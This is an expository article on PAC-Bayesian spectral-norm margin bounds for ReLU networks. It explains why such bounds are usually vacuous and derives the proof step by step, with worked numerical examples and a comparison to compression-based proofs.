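# Spectral-norm margin bounds for ReLU networks and why their values are usually vacuous

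## Generalization, margins and matrix norms

A spectral-norm margin bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a trained neural network classifier will misclassify new examples. Anyone with the network and its training data can compute this limit from how clearly the network separates the classes on that data and how large its weight matrices are. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves the best-known PAC-Bayesian version. For most real networks the limit is far above 100%, so it gives no information about the error rate.

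### Networks, errors and guarantees

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel values, and gives each class a score. The class with the highest score is its prediction. A feedforward network computes the scores in $d$ layers. Layer $i$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_i$, and between layers the network applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number by zero:

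$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1 x))), \qquad \phi(z)=\max(z,0).$$

Here $w$ is the vector of all the weights. Each layer has at most $h$ units, and every input has Euclidean length at most $B$. The formula has no additive bias terms, which practical networks usually include.

The training error is the fraction of the $m$ training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example, and the generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. The theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

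Suppose first that someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, takes as a starting point, then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the added term is 0.007. The probability is over the draw of the training set. If a hundred people each collected 50,000 examples, the inequality would fail for at most one of their samples on average, and that person would have no way of knowing.

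This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the training algorithm chose it for doing well on these same examples. The usual fix is to require the inequality to hold simultaneously for every classifier that training could return, which is called uniform convergence. For a list of $M$ candidates, adding up the $M$ failure probabilities (a "union bound") replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. Because the dependence on $M$ is only logarithmic, a million candidates raise the added term from 0.007 to just 0.014.

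### Why counting parameters fails

Networks have far more than a million candidates. Take one with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are about $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ settings of those weights, and with 50,000 examples the added term comes to about 19. An error rate never exceeds 1, so the inequality is true and useless. A bound with a value of 1 or more is vacuous. (A value slightly below 1 may be of little more use: on ten equally common classes, random guessing already achieves an error of 0.9.)

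A finer count uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of binary classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. For ReLU networks, however, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) reports that the VC dimension grows roughly as depth times the number of weights, so the resulting bound is again vacuous once the weights outnumber the examples.

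Training may reach only a small part of what a network could express, so a better way of counting might still make the approach work. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing the settings. The runs below used neither random cropping of the images nor a penalty on large weights.

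| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

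The same thing happened at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes. A network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

For the Inception network, the generalization gap is 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Any bound on the gap that holds for every data distribution and depends only on the architecture and the number of examples $m$ must be at least about 0.90, because it has to cover the random-label run. The bound has the same value on the true labels, since the architecture and $m$ are unchanged.

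Memorizing does not take an unusually large network either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2m+n$ weights can fit any labels on $m$ distinct inputs of $n$ numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

Larger networks can even generalize better than smaller ones. Neyshabur trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits and found that 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Adding more units, which should have made overfitting worse, lowered the test error further.

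It is debatable how much of this is specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, also fits noisy labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson argues that suitable theory already existed, in bounds that weight candidate functions by a prior preference instead of counting them equally. This is a fair correction to the stronger claims made from the neural-network experiment, but the argument against bounds that count all candidates equally still holds. We therefore need a bound that depends on the particular network that training finds, and the network's margin is a natural quantity to use.

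### What margins do for linear classifiers

There was a good precedent. A linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Its margin on an example is $y\langle w,x\rangle$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the input lies far from the boundary. The margin loss at level $\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace a line of results that began with Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999. One of them, with the length of $w$ written out, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $w$,

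$$\text{test error} \le \text{margin loss at } \gamma + c\,\sqrt{\frac{B^2\|w\|^2/\gamma^2 + \ln(e/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of input coordinates $n$ does not appear. In its place stands $B^2\|w\|^2/\gamma^2$, the squared ratio of norm to margin. If $B\|w\|/\gamma = 10$, the classifier costs as much as one with about 100 parameters, whether its inputs have a thousand coordinates or a billion.

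A large margin helps generalization because it leaves room for error. One proof that Larsen and Schalburg describe projects a unit-length $w$ and inputs of length at most 1 onto $k$ random directions, then rounds the projected $w$ to a grid. With $k$ around $1/\gamma^2$, up to a logarithm, this rarely shifts a margin by more than $\gamma/2$. The rounded classifiers form a finite list of about $e^{ck}$ members, and the union bound over that list contributes about $k$. A larger margin therefore allows a smaller $k$, which shortens the list and tightens the bound.

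Neyshabur and colleagues wanted a similar bound for networks, one that depends on norms and margin but not directly on the number of weights. They partly succeeded, but a factor of $h$ remains in their theorem.

### The quantities on one small matrix

With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Take the simplest possible network, a single layer with

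$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that an input $(x_1, x_2)$ gets the scores $4x_1$ and $3x_2$. Here are four training examples:

| Input | Correct class | Scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 3.2, 1.8 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2, 1.5 | −0.5 |

The network misclassifies the last example, so the training error is 1/4. At $\gamma = 2$ the third example also counts toward the margin loss, which is then 1/2. At $\gamma = 3.5$ the margin loss is 3/4. In a margin bound, a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but raises the margin loss.

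The size of $W$ has more than one measure. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and equals its largest singular value. Here it is 4, the stretch along the first axis. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\sqrt{16+9}=5$. Dividing the squares gives the stable rank,

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2} = \frac{25}{16} \approx 1.56.$$

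The stable rank of a non-zero matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix stretches vectors strongly. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. A matrix with singular values 4 and 0.4 has rank 2 but a stable rank of 1.01. A large matrix whose singular values keep halving (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) has full rank but a stable rank of at most 4/3.

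### From one layer to the whole network

The spectral norm limits a whole network because ReLU never increases a distance. Take two numbers $a$ and $b$. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their difference alone, and if both are negative it makes the difference zero. If $a$ is positive and $b$ negative, the difference falls from $a-b$ to $a$. The same holds coordinate by coordinate for vectors. So only the matrices can push two inputs apart, layer $i$ by a factor of at most $\|W_i\|_2$, and

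$$\|f_w(x)-f_w(x')\| \le \Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_2\Big)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The product in brackets is the Lipschitz product. Setting $x'=0$ shows that no output has norm greater than $B$ times this product. The product is very sensitive to depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 1.1 give about 2.6, and ten layers of spectral norm 2 give 1,024.

It is also only a ceiling. Let the first layer be the matrix $W$ above and the second

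$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Lipschitz product is $4 \times 1 = 4$, but the network stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, because the second layer halves lengths along the direction that the first layer stretches most.

A raw margin depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. The normalized margin, defined here as the margin divided by the Lipschitz product, does not change, because the product also grows tenfold.

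However, a limit on the Lipschitz product is not enough for a useful bound. Neyshabur notes that the guarantee from this limit alone requires a number of examples that grows like the ratio of the product to the margin, raised to the power $n$, where $n$ is the input dimension. For images, $n$ is in the thousands. The theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues also uses the stable ranks of the layers.

### Rescaling the layers

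For any $\alpha>0$, ReLU satisfies $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\phi(z)$. One can therefore multiply one layer by $\alpha$, divide the next by $\alpha$, and keep exactly the same function:

$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_2\,\phi(\alpha W_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x).$$

In the two-layer example, setting $\alpha = 10$ changes the spectral norms from 4 and 1 to 40 and 0.1. Their product is still 4, and the stable ranks stay at 1.56 and 1.25, but the sum of all squared weights rises from 26.25 to about 2,500. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of rescaling to challenge a popular explanation of generalization, that networks that generalize well sit in flat regions of the training loss. It showed that rescaling can make the region around a given network arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

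A complexity measure that changes under rescaling thus partly reflects an arbitrary choice among weights that compute the same function. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not sufficient, since large networks can also represent one function with different weights in other ways. The proof by Neyshabur and colleagues first rescales the layers so that all have the same spectral norm. In the example, setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives both layers spectral norm 2 and reduces the sum of squared weights to 11.25.

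### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

The remaining tool extends the union bound to a continuum of networks. The union bound gives every candidate the same penalty, $\ln M$. One can instead choose a probability distribution $P$ over the candidates before seeing the data and give candidate $f$ the penalty $\ln(1/P(f))$, which is smaller for candidates with higher probability. The distribution $P$ is called the prior. It need not express anyone's beliefs, and the training algorithm need not use it; *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes it as an "analytical device". The only strict requirement here is that $P$ not depend on the training data.

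This doesn't work directly for real-valued weights, because a smooth prior $P$ gives any single network probability zero, which makes the penalty infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by bounding the average error over a distribution $Q$ of networks around the trained one, such as the trained weights plus random noise. $Q$ is called the posterior, but it can be chosen freely, whereas the data and the prior determine the posterior in Bayesian statistics. The theorem bounds the average test error over $Q$ by the average training error over $Q$ plus a term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$ to $P$.

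KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. One draws weights from $Q$, takes the logarithm of how much likelier they are under $Q$ than under $P$, and averages. The result is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If both are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the prior centred at zero and the posterior at the trained weights $w$, the general formula that Alquier gives reduces to

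$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norms enter the bound through this complexity term. With $\sigma = 1$, the term is 13.1 for the two-layer example as first written, 5.6 after balancing and about 1,250 after the rescaling by 10. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ divides the term by four. But noise in the weights also changes the network's scores, and the guarantee for the noisy networks extends to the trained network only if that change is small compared with the margin.

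## Proving the bound step by step

Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, calculating how much noise the margin allows, and evaluating the KL divergence at that noise level.

### The theorem

Let $L_0(f_w)$ be the test error of the network with weights $w$, and $\hat L_\gamma(f_w)$ its margin loss on the $m$ training examples. Write $\Lambda=\|W_1\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2$ for the Lipschitz product and $S$ for the sum of the layers' stable ranks. Choose a margin $\gamma>0$ and a failure probability $\delta$ before seeing the data. Theorem 1 then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every weight vector $w$ satisfies

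$$L_0(f_w) \le \hat L_\gamma(f_w) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d^2h\ln(dh)}{m}\Big(\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma}\Big)^2 S+\frac{\ln(dm/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor that is the same for all networks and data. The bound printed in the paper divides $\ln(dm/\delta)$ by $\gamma^2m$, but the proof only justifies dividing it by $m$, so when $\gamma > 1$ the printed term is smaller than the proven one.

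The theorem has several conditions:

- The layers are fully connected, with ReLU between them and no biases. To include biases, one can append a constant 1 to the input and absorb them into the weight matrices, a common device that Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, also use.
- Every possible input has length at most $B$, including inputs outside the training set.
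- The width $h$ must be at least the number of inputs $n$ as well as the size of every layer, because the proof treats each $W_i$ as at most an $h\times h$ matrix. A full-size CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a network on such images with 512 units per layer needs $h=3{,}072$.
- Anyone who wants to pick $\gamma$ after looking at the margins needs a further union bound over the candidate values.

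Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already proved a similar bound with a covering-number argument. The proof below is shorter and shows which step produces each factor in the theorem.

### McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem

The starting point is an inequality about changing from one distribution to another. For any function $\psi$ of a network, any prior $P$ and any posterior $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\psi(f) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\,e^{\psi(f)}.$$

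Alquier credits the finite case to Kullback and the general one to Donsker and Varadhan. Multiplying the density of $P$ by $e^{\psi}$ and normalizing gives a new distribution $P_\psi$. The right side minus the left side equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\psi)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds.

This inequality replaces the union bound. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it relates all posteriors to a single random quantity, $\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\psi}$, so the proof needs a probabilistic argument only for that quantity.

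Now let $g(f)$ be the amount by which the test error of $f$ exceeds its training error, or zero if it doesn't, and let $\psi(f)=2(m-1)\,g(f)^2$. For a fixed $f$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that $g(f)\ge\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Integrating this tail shows that the average of $e^{\psi(f)}$ over training sets is at most $m$. We can swap the averages over $P$ and over training sets only because the prior $P$ does not depend on the training set. The swap shows that the average of $\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\psi}$ over training sets is also at most $m$.

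By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_P\,e^\psi$ exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Otherwise, for every $Q$ at once,

$$2(m-1)\,(\mathbb{E}_Q\, g)^2 \le 2(m-1)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\, g^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{m}{\delta},$$

and solving for $\mathbb{E}_Q\,g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{test error}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

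The same argument works for any loss between 0 and 1. Other choices of $\psi$ give other PAC-Bayes bounds. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) uses a constant times the gap itself.

*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Mukherjee, 2020) re-derives the spectral-norm bound from this form of the theorem. Neyshabur and colleagues use an older version by McAllester, in which the added term, $2\sqrt{2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2m/\delta))/(m-1)}$, is a little over four times as large.

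### From the noisy networks to the trained one

So far the guarantee concerns an average over noisy networks. Lemma 1 transfers it to the network without noise. Let $u$ be random noise added to the weights $w$, and suppose that with probability at least 1/2 it moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$, on every input of length at most $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, for all such $w$ and $u$,

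$$L_0(f_w) \le \hat L_\gamma(f_w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)$ is the divergence of the distribution of the noisy weights from the prior.

A draw of the noise $u$ is good if it moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of $w+u$, let $\tilde Q$ be $Q$ conditioned on the draw being good, and let $\tilde w$ be weights drawn from $\tilde Q$. A margin is a difference between two scores, so replacing $w$ with $\tilde w$ moves it by less than $\gamma/2$.

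- If the original network misclassifies an input, its margin there is at most 0, and the noisy network's margin is below $\gamma/2$. Hence $L_0(f_w)\le L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})$.
- If the noisy network's margin on a training example is at most $\gamma/2$, the original margin is below $\gamma$. Hence $\hat L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\le \hat L_\gamma(f_w)$.

The PAC-Bayes theorem, applied to $\tilde Q$ and the margin loss at $\gamma/2$, connects the two inequalities. The resulting bound contains $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\,\|\,P)$, which we still have to compare with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

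Let $Z\ge 1/2$ be the probability of a good draw, and let $\tilde Q^c$ be $Q$ restricted to the bad ones. Splitting the integral that defines the KL divergence gives

$$Z\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\,\|\,P) + (1-Z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q^c\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Z),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $Z$, which is at most $\ln 2$. The term for the bad draws is not negative, so dropping it and dividing by $Z$ yields

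$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\,\|\,P) \le 2\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+1\big).$$

Discarding the bad draws therefore leaves a divergence of at most twice the original plus 2. Substituting this bound into McAllester's older version and using $1<\ln 3$ gives the lemma with its factor of 4.

The first of the two inequalities concerns unseen inputs, so the noise must be harmless on the whole ball of radius $B$, not just on the training set. This requirement brings a worst-case quantity like the Lipschitz product into the bound. Mukherjee proves a variant in which the noise only has to be harmless on the training examples, but its conclusion covers the noisy networks and not the trained one.

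### How noise passes through the layers

Lemma 2 limits how far weight noise can move the output. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$. If $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$ in every layer, then for every input of length at most $B$,

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\| \le e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The proof follows one input through the network. Let $f_w^i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$ before ReLU, and $\Delta_i$ the distance between the noisy and the original version of it. At the next layer the difference has two sources. The noisy matrix $W_{i+1}+U_{i+1}$ passes on the difference that has already built up, and $U_{i+1}$ acts on the original signal. ReLU increases neither distances nor lengths, so

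$$\Delta_{i+1} \le \big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\,\Delta_i + \|U_{i+1}\|_2\,\|f_w^i(x)\|.$$

The original signal has length at most $B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2$. It helps to measure errors relative to this ceiling. Put $r_i=\Delta_i/(B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2)$ and $s_i=\|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$, which is at most $1/d$. The inequality becomes

$$r_{i+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)\,r_i+s_{i+1},\qquad r_0=0.$$

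By induction, $r_i\le(1+1/d)^{i}\,(s_1+\dots+s_i)$. At $i=d$ the factor is $(1+1/d)^d$, which is less than $e$, and the lemma follows.

The factor $e$ appears because each of the $d$ layers can increase the accumulated relative error by a fraction of at most $1/d$, and these increases compound. The condition on the noise size keeps each increase this small. If the condition allowed 10% noise in every layer regardless of depth, the noise from the first layer of a 50-layer network could grow by a factor of $1.1^{49}$, or about 107.

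Take the two-layer example again, with its layers balanced:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

On inputs with positive coordinates, the network's scores are $2x_1$ and $3x_2$. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry changes them to $2.31x_1$ and $3.36x_2$, so on inputs of length 1 the output moves by at most 0.36. The lemma's upper bound is $e\times4\times(0.05+0.05)\approx1.09$, about three times the true maximum.

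### Choosing the noise level

The proof uses one noise level $\sigma$ for all the weights, and this works best if the layers have equal spectral norms. Let $\beta=(\prod_i\|W_i\|_2)^{1/d}$ and replace each $W_i$ by $\beta W_i/\|W_i\|_2$. The scaling factors multiply to 1, so this changes neither the function nor any quantity in the theorem, and we can assume from here on that every layer has spectral norm $\beta$. (If some layer is zero, the network outputs zero everywhere, its margin loss is 1 and the theorem holds trivially.)

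Now draw every entry of every $U_i$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. On an input of length 1, each of the $h$ outputs of $U_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the output vector has length around $\sigma\sqrt h$. To cover all inputs simultaneously, Neyshabur and colleagues use an inequality for random matrices due to Tropp:

$$\Pr\big[\|U_i\|_2>t\big]\le 2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}.$$

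Adding up the failure probabilities of the $d$ layers gives $2dh\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}$, which equals 1/2 at $t=\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. With probability at least 1/2, then, no layer's noise has spectral norm above this $t$, and by Lemma 2 the output moves by at most

$$e\,B\,\beta^d\cdot\frac{d\,t}{\beta} = \sqrt2\,e\,d\,B\,\beta^{d-1}\,\sigma\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}.$$

Lemma 1 allows a movement of $\gamma/4$. The proof takes

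$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

The number 42 is $4\sqrt2\,e^2\approx41.8$ rounded up. With the exact $\beta$, a constant slightly above $4\sqrt2\,e\approx15.4$ would be enough. The additional factor of $e$ allows for an approximate $\beta$, which the prior will require.

One condition remains. Lemma 2 applies only if $t\le\beta/d$, and Mukherjee points out that the original proof omits this check. He adds the condition as a separate cap on $\sigma$, but the cap turns out to be unnecessary. Substituting the chosen $\sigma$ into $t\le\beta/d$ gives

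$$B\beta^d\ge\frac{\sqrt2}{42}\,\gamma\approx0.034\,\gamma.$$

Every score has absolute value at most $B\beta^d$. If $B\beta^d<0.5\,\gamma$, every margin is below $\gamma$, so the margin loss is 1 and the theorem holds trivially. All other networks have $B\beta^d\ge0.5\,\gamma$ and easily meet the condition. Using an approximate $\beta$ raises the requirement to $0.092\,\gamma$, still far below $0.5\,\gamma$.

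The proof uses a probability of 1/2 for convenience. For three layers of 512 units, requiring good noise with probability 0.9 would lower $\sigma$ slightly, but restricting to good draws would multiply the KL divergence by 1.11 instead of 2. Together, these changes would reduce the divergence in the bound by about a third.

### The KL term

With the prior $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ and the posterior $\mathcal N(w,\sigma^2I)$, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Inserting $\sigma$, and using $\|W_i\|_2=\beta$ for every layer,

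$$\mathrm{KL} = 882\;d^2\,h\ln(4dh)\,\Big(\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma}\Big)^2 S.$$

We have now derived each factor of the theorem. The $d^2$ arises because we split the tolerance $\gamma/4$ among the $d$ layers, and $h\ln(4dh)$ comes from the spectral norm of Gaussian noise. The Lipschitz product $\Lambda$ is the worst-case magnification of that noise. The stable ranks appear because the divergence depends on the squared length of $w$ measured in units of $\beta$.

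The KL divergence is large even for tiny networks. The balanced two-layer example has eight weights, and the non-zero ones lie between 1 and 2. With $B=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives $\sigma\approx0.0025$. The KL divergence is then about 880,000, and the added term in Lemma 1 drops below 1 only with more than 14 million examples. A union bound over all possible settings of the eight weights, stored in 32 bits each, gives an added term below 1 with fewer than 100 examples.

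### A grid of priors

The proof is not finished, because the prior must not depend on the data, but its $\sigma$ depends on $\beta$, which depends on the trained weights. The posterior uses the same $\sigma$, which is fine because a posterior may depend on the data.

If the prior's variance is fixed in advance and only the posterior's varies, the KL divergence between the two Gaussians contains the extra term $\frac N2(r-1-\ln r)$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $r$ is the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. In a network with 1.65 million weights, a posterior $\sigma$ just 10% above the prior's makes this term about 16,000.

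It is much more efficient to prepare several priors. Before seeing the data, we choose $K$ values of $\hat\beta$, calculate a $\sigma$ from each, and apply Lemma 1 to each resulting prior with failure probability $\delta/K$. By the union bound, all $K$ guarantees hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, we use the guarantee whose $\hat\beta$ is closest to the actual $\beta$.

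The list of values $\hat\beta$ can be short. If $\hat\beta$ is within $\beta/d$ of $\beta$, then $\hat\beta^{d-1}$ is within a factor of $e$ of $\beta^{d-1}$, and the constant 42 allows for this factor. Only values of $\beta$ between $(\gamma/2B)^{1/d}$ and $(\gamma\sqrt m/2B)^{1/d}$ matter, because the theorem holds trivially outside this range. Below it the margin loss is 1, and above it the complexity term exceeds 1. About $K=d\,m^{1/(2d)}$ equally spaced values cover the range. For three layers and 50,000 examples that is 19 values, which add $\ln 19\approx2.9$ to the KL divergence. The theorem includes this term in $\ln(dm/\delta)$, which completes the proof.

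Approximating $\beta$ loosens the bound more than the list does. It can raise the constant 882 by a factor of $e^2$, to about 6,500. After the square root and the factor of 4 from Lemma 1, the constant hidden in the $O(\cdot)$ is about 320. A grid 100 times finer adds only 4.6 to the logarithm and removes nearly all the loss from the approximation. Combined with the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem, it reduces the constant to about 11 without changing the bound's dependence on the network.

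### Noise tolerance as an explanation

Dividing the noise level by the common spectral norm gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{\beta}=\frac{1}{42\,d\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{B\Lambda}.$$

For a given architecture and $B$, the proof permits relative noise proportional to the normalized margin. Doubling the normalized margin doubles the permitted noise and reduces the KL divergence to a quarter.

This suggests an explanation of generalization. When a network's margin is large relative to its Lipschitz product, small changes to the weights don't change its predictions. The weights then need to be known only roughly, and rough values can hold less information about the training sample. Averaged over training sets, the KL divergence is an upper bound on this information, measured as the mutual information between the sample and the noisy weights.

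A random label chosen from ten classes carries $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats (units of information), so 50,000 random labels carry about 115,000. If the noisy networks still reproduce all these labels, their weights must contain that much information, and the KL divergence must average at least 115,000. The sharper PAC-Bayes theorem then gives an added term of at least 1.07, which is correctly above the true gap of about 0.9.

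The KL divergence in the proof is a poor estimate of the precision the weights need, though. For a single weight of 1 with noise $\sigma=0.1$, it equals 50. A prior with standard deviation 1 would give only 2.3, close to what one would expect for a number known to about one decimal place. But this wider prior gives about 1.8 even for a weight of zero, so the total grows with the number of weights, whereas a zero weight contributes nothing under the proof's prior.

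*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea behind the theorem to work in the 1990s by Hinton and van Camp and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who linked good generalization to flat minima of the training loss. In 2001, Langford and Caruana quantified flatness as stability under weight noise and used PAC-Bayes to derive a bound for small networks. Lemma 2 extends this to networks of any depth by bounding how sharp the region around the weights can be.

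Flatness means little, however, without a scale for the noise. Rescaling the two-layer example so that its spectral norms are 40 and 0.1 leaves the scores at $2x_1$ and $3x_2$. But adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry now changes them to about $6.0x_1$ and $6.0x_2$, so the output can move by 4.0, compared with 0.36 when the layers were balanced. The same function now looks eleven times sharper, which quantifies the objection by Dinh and colleagues.

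The KL divergence partly addresses the problem of rescaling by comparing the noise with the size of the weights, in the ratio $\|w\|^2/\sigma^2$. This ratio can still change under rescaling, so the proof balances the layers first. Even then, a single $\sigma$ is a crude choice because, as Yi and colleagues object, it treats all weights as equally sensitive.

### A second proof by compression

Arora and colleagues prove the same bound, up to logarithmic factors, by replacing the trained network with one that has fewer parameters and nearly the same scores, and then counting the possible replacements. Their proof doesn't use noise or KL divergence.

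To simplify one layer, they remove every singular value of $W$ that is smaller than $\tau\|W\|_2$, for some threshold $\tau$. The removed part has spectral norm at most $\tau\|W\|_2$. If $k$ singular values remain, each is at least $\tau\|W\|_2$, so $\|W\|_F^2\ge k\,\tau^2\|W\|_2^2$ and

$$k\le\frac{1}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

The remaining rank is therefore at most the stable rank divided by $\tau^2$. This bound can be loose. For singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with $\tau=0.1$, only four remain, while the bound is 133.

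Now truncate every layer. The removed parts take the place of the noise $U_i$ in Lemma 2, and the threshold

$$\tau=\frac{\gamma}{4\,e\,d\,B\Lambda}$$

keeps the change in the output within $\gamma/4$. An $h\times h$ matrix of rank $k$ is the product of an $h\times k$ and a $k\times h$ matrix, so $2hk$ numbers describe it. Adding up the layers, the number of parameters is at most

$$q = 32\,e^2\,d^2\,h\,\Big(\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma}\Big)^2 S.$$

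(The paper lets the output change by $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma/4$, so its threshold is about four times as large. It also drops the factor $1/\gamma^2$ from its printed count.)

Rounding each parameter to one of $R$ values leaves at most $R^q$ networks, and the union bound adds a term of about $\sqrt{q\ln R/(2m)}$. Since the truncated network stays close to the original on all inputs in the ball, the two inequalities from Lemma 1 extend the guarantee to the original network. The result is Theorem 1 with a different logarithm. The constants also agree, since apart from a small allowance for rounding, $\tfrac12q\ln R$ is the KL divergence for an exactly known $\beta$ with $\ln R$ in place of $\ln(4dh)$.

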